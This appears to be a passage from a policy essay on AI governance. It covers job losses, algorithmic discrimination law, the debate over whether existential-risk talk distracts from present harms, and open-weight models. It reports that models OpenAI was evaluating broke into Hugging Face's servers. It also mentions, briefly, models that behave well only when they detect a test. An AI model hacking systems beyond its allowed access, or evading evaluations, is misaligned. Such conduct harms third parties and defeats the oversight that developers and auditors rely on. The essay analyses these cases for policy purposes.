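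Estimates of job losses also depend on how tasks are converted into jobs. If AI takes over 60% of the work of ten clerks, four clerks could do the rest, so six might lose their jobs. But if the service becomes cheaper and customers want two and a half times as much of it, the employer will still need all ten. Researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had used a similar method in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), with human raters as well as a model. They estimated that about 19% of American workers could see at least half their tasks affected, but warned that this measured exposure and did not predict job losses.

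In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no general collapse in employment. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The Banque de France similarly reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in graduate hiring, since other things also reduce hiring.

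None of this disproves a ten-year forecast, because the losses could come late and AI is improving quickly. But at an even pace, the United States would be losing nearly ten million jobs a year, and nothing like that has happened.

The studies also point to a gap in the laws that unions have won. A company that stops hiring junior staff because of AI lays nobody off, so SB 951 does not require it to give notice. Union contracts mostly protect people who already have jobs. SB 951 does direct a state agency to study AI's effect on hiring, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored it.

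### Automated decisions and civil rights

Civil-rights law gives job applicants some protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that even a neutral-looking test can break that law if it excludes one group disproportionately and the employer can't show that the test relates to the job. This doctrine, called disparate impact, suits cases about software because nobody has to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but people can still bring their own.

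Similar cases have arisen in housing. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat because of a low score from the tenant-screening company SafeRent, despite a reference showing she had paid her rent on time for 17 years. In 2024 SafeRent, without admitting fault, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a class action over its scores.

The best-known research on biased AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and skin tone. They used the photographs to test commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. The worst error rate among the three companies' products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy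 score would have hidden most of this difference.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies named in the first study had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women to between about 1.5% and 17%, apparently because of the publicity. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

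Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some groups, including Black and East Asian people, than two white people. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups, so large disparities were avoidable.

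The way police use face recognition matters as well as its accuracy, as the case of Robert Williams shows. In 2019 face-recognition software matched a blurry video of a shoplifter in Detroit to Williams's old driving-licence photo. Police put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams despite having seen only the video, not the theft itself. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches in the United States.

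Several people had checked the match before Williams's arrest, but the check was nearly useless. The software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who then compares the same faces is likely to repeat its mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a face-recognition match without independent evidence, and a line-up that follows the match does not count. California's SB 947 is weaker on this point, because it lets a manager corroborate the software's recommendation with the same data that produced it.

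Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a broader proposal, the AI Civil Rights Act, in 2024 and reintroduced it with Representative Yvette Clarke of New York in December 2025. It would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions about work, housing, credit, health care, criminal justice and similar matters. Independent auditors would examine systems before use when harm was plausible, and companies would have to review the effects every year afterwards. Individuals, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could sue. Congress has not passed the bill.

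### One hiring system under two kinds of rule

Labour and civil-rights groups mostly want rules on how organisations use AI, because the harm depends on the use. A model that is harmless when used to summarise meetings may be unlawful when used to assess job applicants. The employer or police force using the model also has the power to hire, fire or arrest, and holds the records that show who was disadvantaged.

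Frontier safety rules focus on the developer. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule about proper use won't stop a person already willing to commit murder. The developer has to find and control that ability before the model spreads. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, therefore applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whatever their customers do with it. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

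A hypothetical hiring case shows how little the two kinds of rule overlap. An employer buys software that ranks job applicants using a frontier model, then interviews 120 of the 600 men (20%) and 48 of the 400 women (12%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact, so the employer may have to show that the ranking relates to the job. California's civil-rights rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, also apply to the ranking.

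The cause might be an instruction the software vendor added, such as to mark people down for gaps in employment, a practice that often affects mothers. The model's developer could have tested for dangerous knowledge, hacking ability and attempts to escape human control, and found nothing wrong. The table compares other ways this system, or the model behind it, could fail.

| What goes wrong | Labour and civil-rights rules | Frontier safety rules |
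|---|---|---|
| The employer fires a recruit because of a false report from the software | SB 947 requires a person to corroborate it | Miss it |
| Many employers use the same model, and it rejects the same people everywhere | Often miss it, because each employer's figures can look fair | Miss it, although the developer may be best placed to notice |
| A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's computers | Miss it | Tests and safeguards may prevent it |
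| The model behaves well only when it detects a test | Miss it, and the bias audit may be wrong too | May find it, but tests for this are unreliable |

SB 947's rule about human corroboration covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on civil-rights law.

The AI Civil Rights Act would cover developers as well as users of decision-making software, although its coverage would depend on what the software decides, not on how capable it is. Courts may also extend existing law to developers. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs after applying through Workday's hiring software, sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

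Rules on how AI is used apply equally to open and closed models. An employer that downloads a model's weights has the same duties to applicants as one that pays for an API. These rules therefore give someone concerned only with discrimination at work little reason to demand a licence for frontier models or to oppose open weights.

### Where the two agendas meet

Some safety campaigners and unions already make similar demands. In Common Dreams (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, urged Democrats to combine clear safety rules and liability with preparation for economic disruption. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, called unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in an AFL-CIO statement. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for frontier safety laws, also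 signed the workers' letter to Congress that the Economic Policy Institute helped organise. The letter calls for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states, which would protect state laws on both frontier AI and labour.

The AFL-CIO wants employers to test AI before and during use, while frontier safety advocates want developers to test models before release. Neither test can replace the other, because developers don't know how each employer will use a model and employers can't examine a model for dangerous abilities. But both tests fail if a model detects them and changes its behaviour, so unions have a practical interest in what looks like a specialist AI safety problem. Developers could also be required to share their test results with the companies that build on their models.

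Liability would give every company in the chain a reason to run these tests properly. The AFL-CIO wants both AI companies and employers to pay significant penalties when their systems harm workers. If only the employer is liable, the developer has less reason to fix a fault that affects thousands of employers. Holding only the developer liable would let employers use the model carelessly. Dividing blame will be harder for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

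Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest point of agreement. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. The AFL-CIO wants to protect workers anywhere who report harm from AI or its misuse. That could include a nurse whose hospital ignores faults in a diagnostic system, as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

Outside audits are popular with both groups, but New York City's experience is discouraging. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law lets employers decide whether their software influences hiring enough to need an audit. A frontier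 AI law that let developers decide which of their models were dangerous enough to need inspection would have the same weakness.

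## Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper over which Timnit Gebru had left Google, but Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter.

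They replied on 31 March that other dangers were more urgent: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands (quoted at length in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse, in a passage reposted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (Axbom, 2023).

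People who call existential risk a distraction may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of extinction takes attention from present harms | Attention is limited, and the two subjects compete for the same share of it | Give hearings, grants and news coverage back to present harms |
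| Warnings advertise the product | Investors, customers or officials are more impressed by a product when its maker calls it dangerous | Discount what companies say about their own models |
| Rules for future systems exempt those on sale | Legislators who pass such rules think they have dealt with AI | Write rules that also cover existing products |
| The feared capabilities are not real | Current methods cannot produce a system able to do what people fear | Regulate AI as ordinary, unreliable software |

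Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity could accept the first three claims but not the last, which denies the danger. A warning that helps sales can still be true.

### Competition for attention

Joy Buolamwini, whose tests exposed errors in commercial face-analysis software, argued in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts money and legislators' time. This is plausible, because people and institutions can only deal with so much at once. But a reader who becomes alarmed about extinction might also take more interest in biased hiring software, and spend less time on subjects unrelated to AI.

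Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this question in three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent.

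The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. Even after reading about extinction, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

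In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third study was larger and found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have to divide limited time and money between issues. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for its hearing, and an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a faulty benefits system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

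Governments have given extinction risk a lot of attention at the highest levels. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already working on bias and job losses. This is probably the clearest case of existential risk taking time from present harms.

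President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, fits the claim less well. It covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Some legislators have adopted the critics' position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

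In US Senate hearings on AI, who testifies may matter more than whether the subject is present harms or existential risk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the hearings did cover present harms. But most of the witnesses came from the technology industry, which could influence a discussion of deepfakes as easily as one of extinction.

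In autumn 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and within weeks vetoed the first No Robo Bosses Act. He later signed a version with weaker penalties. Employers' opposition explains the veto and the weaker penalties better than fear of extinction does, though the timing might suggest that existential risk had distracted from present harms.

The evidence on money is mixed. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. But in November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation increased its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice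 League from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant, and also increased its support for Gebru's institute.

Safety research has attracted more money, but groups working on present harms did not lose their funding when extinction risk became front-page news. They might have received even more without the competition, depending on where the safety money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors might have paid for malaria nets before audits of hiring software.

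Google searches don't show much distraction either. Search interest in prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the alarm about existential risk in spring 2023. Copyright may be an exception, since searches for it tended to be lower when searches for existential risk were higher, after allowing for general interest in AI. Many other things affect what people search for, so this is weak evidence.

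Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such warnings had failed to produce lasting campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. On this evidence, safety campaigners have their own reasons to talk about present harms.

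### When the calculation favours the future

Loi and colleagues have a stronger argument about priorities, which the survey experiments don't address. They criticize longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist multiplies the probability of a disaster by everything humanity would lose, including all the people who would never be born. Loi and colleagues argue that present harms, however serious, can't outweigh such a disaster in this calculation.

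Suppose a foundation can fund either a health programme that will certainly save 10,000 lives or research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If it counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the research saves 8,000 lives on average, fewer than the health programme. If it also counts a trillion future people, the research saves about a million lives on average, more than any health programme at that price could. That result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can check.

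Loi and colleagues are right that this arithmetic gives a guess far too much influence. They also object that it treats rights and dignity as amounts that a larger number can outweigh. But many people who worry about AI don't base their concern on future generations. If the research lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 living people on average, more than the health programme would. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Someone who believes that figure has reason to worry for their own sake.

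Loi and colleagues also give an example of influence. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that people worried about extinction gained access to Congress, as unions and companies do. To show distraction, Loi and colleagues would have to identify a bill or hearing on present harms that Heinrich gave up.

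### Warnings as advertisements

The AI Now Institute makes the commercial version of the argument in *The AGI Mythology*. It argues that a central part of the companies' pitch to investors is the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, will transform society. Warnings that AGI could end the world also serve this pitch, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which calls artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets".

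Recent experience gives people good reason to be suspicious. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, told Transformer for *The left is missing out on AI* that technology investors had spent the previous decade on cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Claims about AI can also move markets. In spring 2026, shares in cybersecurity companies fell after Anthropic confirmed it was testing a powerful new model, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

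Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Transformer that people new to the subject are baffled when chief executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it. They conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. But each executive may believe that somebody more reckless will build the technology anyway. That belief is convenient, but it could be sincere, and competition between companies would produce the same behaviour.

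Warnings about AI's dangers can also cost companies money. In June 2026, the American government treated Anthropic's two most advanced models as dangerous and forced the company to withdraw them, and Anthropic lost sales. Some warnings come from people with little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

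Anyone who discounts executives' warnings as advertising should also discount their promises of medical breakthroughs just as heavily.

### Rules for machines that do not exist

Sarah Myers West complained that OpenAI's requests for regulation left out everything it was already selling. "There's always a qualifier," she told a reporter in a 2023 interview that the AI Now Institute republished. The pause letter likewise would have stopped the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 while GPT-4 stayed on sale. PC Gamer points out that the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the foundation of Elon Musk, who signed the letter and had just registered an AI company.

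AlgorithmWatch's paper explains why such rules might suit the industry. Companies keep their profits if AI remains controllable, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, they can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence, without paying for the damage their current products do.

This argument is persuasive about research grants and open letters, but much less so about a pause on training new models. A company that has borrowed billions for data centres would still owe interest during a pause, and a ban on future systems could ruin a developer whose share price depends on building them.

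Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the goal of building AGI. Their 2024 paper is about what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. An engineer can test a system with a specific purpose, such as reading X-rays, against that purpose. In their abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society website, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A law about "AGI" would have the same problem, because a company could always deny that its latest model qualified.

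DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the movement to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. It describes the result as systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything about a loosely connected set of beliefs. Even if the history is right, it explains only why some people want to build AGI. A person can fear AGI without sharing any of those beliefs, and the pause letter called on the people building it to stop.

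The point about testing is more useful, and legislators can act on it without giving up on frontier rules. They can require tests for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, instead of asking whether a model is "general". They can also set a threshold that covers more products as developers train larger models, as SB 53's computing-power threshold does. West's objection is then a reason to check where the threshold lies and to pass other laws for products below it. It would defeat the case for frontier rules only if legislators had to choose between the two kinds of law, and California has passed both.

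### What a stochastic parrot can do

Bender is the main source of the claim that the feared capabilities are not real. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Bender (2024) argues that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model with access only to the forms cannot learn the meanings. In this view, any sense in the model's output comes from the reader. The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a machine that strings words together by probability, as a parrot repeats sounds.

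Other researchers have cited the 2021 paper around 8,000 times, and Transformer found versions of its thesis in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Bender argues that a word-guessing model cannot learn meaning "in principle", so no test result could refute her claim. Popular versions tend to turn this theory about meaning into a prediction that such models will soon stop improving, which is much easier to check.

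The view that AI's abilities are overstated has held up badly. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that the pace of improvement would stall, a few weeks before three companies released much stronger models. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's servers. On Bender's account, readers supply the meaning of a model's text, but a computer doesn't fill in missing meaning, so commands that only looked right would have failed in the break-in.

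Developers now also follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained towards those that people prefer or that are correct. A model trained on whether its programs run is learning from more than the form of words, so Bender's premise about training no longer describes the best systems.

Safety doesn't depend on whether any of this is understanding, which a defender of the thesis can still deny, perhaps rightly. A model that breaks into a computer does the same damage whether or not it knows what a computer is. Transformer compares the dismissal of AI as "just" prediction with the old argument that carbon dioxide, at 0.04% of the atmosphere, is too scarce to warm the planet. The error in both cases is to treat a description of how something works as a measure of what it can do.

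Many of the concerns in the 2021 paper, including energy use, bias and the views that models absorb from their training data, don't depend on the thesis. The point that treating software as a person lets its makers avoid blame doesn't depend on it either. Strong models are not proof of existential risk, because extinction would require systems that people could not control and that had the means and some reason to do enormous harm. Bristow and colleagues identify how likely such agents are as a root of the dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety camps, and one break-in does little to settle that question.

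### Is the left losing the argument?

In his Transformer essay, Dan Kagan-Kans accuses the left of refusing to take AI seriously and leaving the subject to the right. He finds the left's position on jobs confused, because the same writers say that managers will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. These claims are less contradictory than they sound, since managers can buy software that doesn't do the job. But Kagan-Kans is right that this position leaves the left unprepared if the software does work.

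Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation for the scepticism is that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress often went to companies, partly because the companies had the computing power. Those who stayed in universities were more doubtful on average, and left-wing readers tend to trust universities more than companies. This split may have made both groups of researchers overconfident.

Others think the left is doing well. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy recommends a rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant, which makes a strong case that the left currently dominates the subject. Bracy's own work is some evidence for this, since her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil-rights and consumer groups that has worked for AI rules in California. Kagan-Kans also exempts politicians from much of his criticism and describes Bernie Sanders as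 suddenly frantic about AI.

Bracy nevertheless sides mostly with the critics. She thinks it hardly matters politically whether AGI is close, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for what AI is now and what it could become. She thinks the industry's own behaviour caused much of the public's hostility to it. In her view, the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. It is hard to persuade people that a technology threatens what they love while also telling them it is fake.

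A more urgent version came in August 2026 from One Thousand Means, a newsletter that covers AI governance from the left. Its writer praised campaigns against data centres and against chatbots that pose as therapists or lawyers, but noted that these target AI's inputs and its failures. The writer argued that left-wing campaigners should also prepare for AI that succeeds at dangerous tasks. The piece aimed to persuade readers who distrust companies but don't believe AI threatens extinction, because a company that carelessly builds a hazardous product is a familiar opponent.

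These writers are partly assessing different things. Merchant could be right that the movement is winning public sympathy and laws on hiring software, even if One Thousand Means is right that it has little to say about the most capable models.

### How politicians used the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The incident was a present harm, since it had a victim and may have broken the law. It was also a small example of an AI system acting outside its developer's control, which safety researchers had feared.

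One Thousand Means overstated its case in complaining that the organised left had been silent about the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, had called for an investigation and stronger federal oversight on 31 July in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the break-in had "shattered the premise" that existing safety practices could contain frontier systems. Rep. Greg Casar, who later joined Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence, demanded answers from OpenAI in a letter.

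Republicans used the incident too. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries by senators of both parties in September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. In this case, contrary to the distraction argument, fear of a future disaster drew attention to a breach that had already happened.

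At a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman had declined to attend, Hawley asked why AI developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage they cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. The group sought a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

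Liability appeals to people on both sides of the argument because a court can decide who was careless without deciding whether AI poses an existential risk. It also answers the Stochastic Parrots concern about blame, because a lawsuit names the company, whereas saying that a model "went rogue" makes the software sound responsible.

But liability would not satisfy those who fear a disaster too large for any company to pay for. After a series of such break-ins, Sanders went further and wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. One Thousand Means quotes him telling them to pause AI development and "stand by your words", or the Senate would act.

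The letter turns the claim that the warnings are advertising into a demand. Executives should stop if they believe their warnings, and if they don't, they have frightened the public to sell a product and shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Neither Sanders nor a voter who thinks the whole industry is a con has to know which is true. One Thousand Means says that he is "calling their bluff", which is a neat answer to critics who think repeating the warnings helps the companies.

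An executive could escape the dilemma by arguing that if one company stops alone, a rival will simply take the lead. Sanders made that argument harder to use by writing to three executives together and threatening a law that would bind all three. Companies outside the United States would remain a problem, and the senators at Hawley's hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

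### Mistrust between progressives and safety campaigners

Sanders is unusual in taking both existential risk and present harms seriously. When he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their data-centre moratorium in March 2026, he spoke at length about human extinction. Transformer noted that Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Vice President Kamala Harris had also applied the word to present harms in 2023, when she suggested that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was existential for the patient.

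To a safety campaigner, the word "existential" seems to lose its meaning when it is applied to high electricity bills, which don't threaten human survival. Many progressives think the broader use corrects a definition that counts a danger as existential only when it threatens comfortable people too. In practice, a law that lowered electricity bills but let companies train any model they liked could satisfy some of the moratorium's supporters. The analyst Anton Leicht expects unions and environmental groups to win such trade-offs, because they have larger lobbies and more members than the people worried about catastrophe.

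The suspicion is mutual. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. Bracy complains that those groups are better funded than hers and seem to save their harshest criticism for the left. Ó hÉigeartaigh says critics regularly call him a useful idiot for large technology companies.

Bristow and colleagues set out older grievances between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers describe the safety camp as a narrow group of well-educated, affluent white men who worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. Safety researchers complain that their critics answer arguments with insults, and compare working only on bias to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Yet both camps think technology companies neglect their responsibilities and support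 many of the same regulations.

Election money has made cooperation harder. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Innovation Council Action, a group with the blessing of Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. Anthropic set up a political committee, AnthroPAC, which takes up to $5,000 from each employee and supports candidates from both parties. Ocasio-Cortez called on Democrats to refuse donations from the AI industry. In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates found themselves opposing progressives who gave existential risk little weight.

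In a comment below that article, One Thousand Means claimed that progressives would never trust Anthropic again after it helped to defeat Nida Allam, a progressive candidate for Congress in North Carolina. The comment also discussed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress on a promise to regulate AI. According to One Thousand Means, progressives liked Bores when OpenAI's money was working against him, but lost their enthusiasm when Anthropic's money began to support him. This is one campaigner's impression, not a survey, but it is what we would expect if progressives distrust large companies by default.

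Bores wanted to regulate AI before and after the money arrived. Voters can learn something from his donors about whom Anthropic expects to be useful, but they could learn more from his bills. The comment suggested that Anthropic should have spent only enough to cancel out OpenAI's money, without choosing candidates of its own. Anthropic might have lost less goodwill that way, but a company would still be deciding how much opposition a politician should face, which would worry anyone who wants large companies out of elections.

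## Open weights: support, scepticism and opposition on the left

Progressives who distrust AI companies disagree about the open-weight models those companies release. Lina Khan's FTC welcomed open weights as a way for small companies to enter the market, while some antimonopoly scholars think they will change little. Others on the left reject the campaign for open weights because it leaves ownership unchanged and because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

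### Lina Khan's case for release

Khan made her case for open weights in July 2024 to founders at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in start-ups. Building a model is expensive, and the largest technology companies have a head start. Khan argued that a start-up that can download a finished model can spend its investors' money on a product instead, and has less reason to fear that a developer will suddenly raise the price of API access. She cited the precedent of Linux, a free operating system that runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN.

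Two weeks earlier, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology had made a similar argument in a post. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, quoted their point that some open models run on a customer's own device, which can improve "privacy, security, and auditability". Auditability matters most to people who test AI for bias or danger. A researcher who uses an API sees only the model's answers, and the developer can change the model halfway through a study or close the researcher's account. With the weights, the researcher can repeat a test on the same model and examine its inner workings. Developers usually keep the training data secret, though, so the researcher may find a bias without learning its source.

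Khan also warned the founders that a company could publish its early models to attract developers, then keep later models to itself once they depended on it. She compared this with Facebook, which let outside developers build apps that worked with its service and later restricted those that challenged it. She also warned that a company could write licence terms that stopped others from competing, and that criminals could use open models to clone voices for fraud or make sexual images of people without their consent.

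The Facebook comparison makes access to open weights look less secure than it is. Facebook could cut off an app because the app needed Facebook's servers, but a start-up that has downloaded a model can keep using it. If the developer later decides against open release, the start-up loses access only to new versions. That can still hurt the start-up, since a year-old model is often far behind the best ones.

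The FTC removed the staff post in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The removal probably did not reflect a change of policy on open models, because the White House, in its AI Action Plan that July, had encouraged companies to publish weights. The agency had deleted more than 300 other posts in March, most of them from Khan's time as chair.

### Why open models may leave the largest companies in place

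Narechania and Sitaraman give four reasons not to rely on open models to fix concentration. One is that openness is a matter of degree, so the claim that it produces competition means little until someone specifies what a developer has released and on what terms. Another is that publishing a model does nothing about concentration in the chips and cloud computing that models run on.

Companies that build on open models still depend on those layers, so the layers' owners have ways to put these companies out of business. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. This let Amazon profit from the work of MongoDB's developers by competing with them.

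Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that dominant companies use openness to extend their reach. Google publishes the code of its Android phone system, so developers write many apps for it, which helps Google compete with Apple. But phone buyers still have only two realistic choices. Meta released PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models that became the most popular among academic researchers, so Meta can now easily use what those researchers produce.

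Both sides cite Linux as evidence. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that it never seriously challenged Microsoft and Apple on personal computers. Khan is right that it runs much of the world's computing, but a lot of that computing happens in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Free software helped new companies to start and a few companies to build enormous cloud businesses.

A hypothetical start-up pays a closed developer $15 for a thousand answers, of which $10 covers computing and $5 is the charge for the model. It then switches to an equally good open model and rents the computing itself from a cloud company for $10, saving $5. If the cloud company raises its price to $13, the start-up keeps only $2 of the saving and the cloud company takes the other $3.

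The cloud company can do this only if the start-up cannot switch to another cloud. An open model can run on any cloud with suitable chips, whereas a closed developer may offer its model through only one or two. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) cites research by Nagle and colleagues, which found that open models can increase competition among the cloud companies that run them. This supports Khan's argument, although such competition depends on those companies having spare chips.

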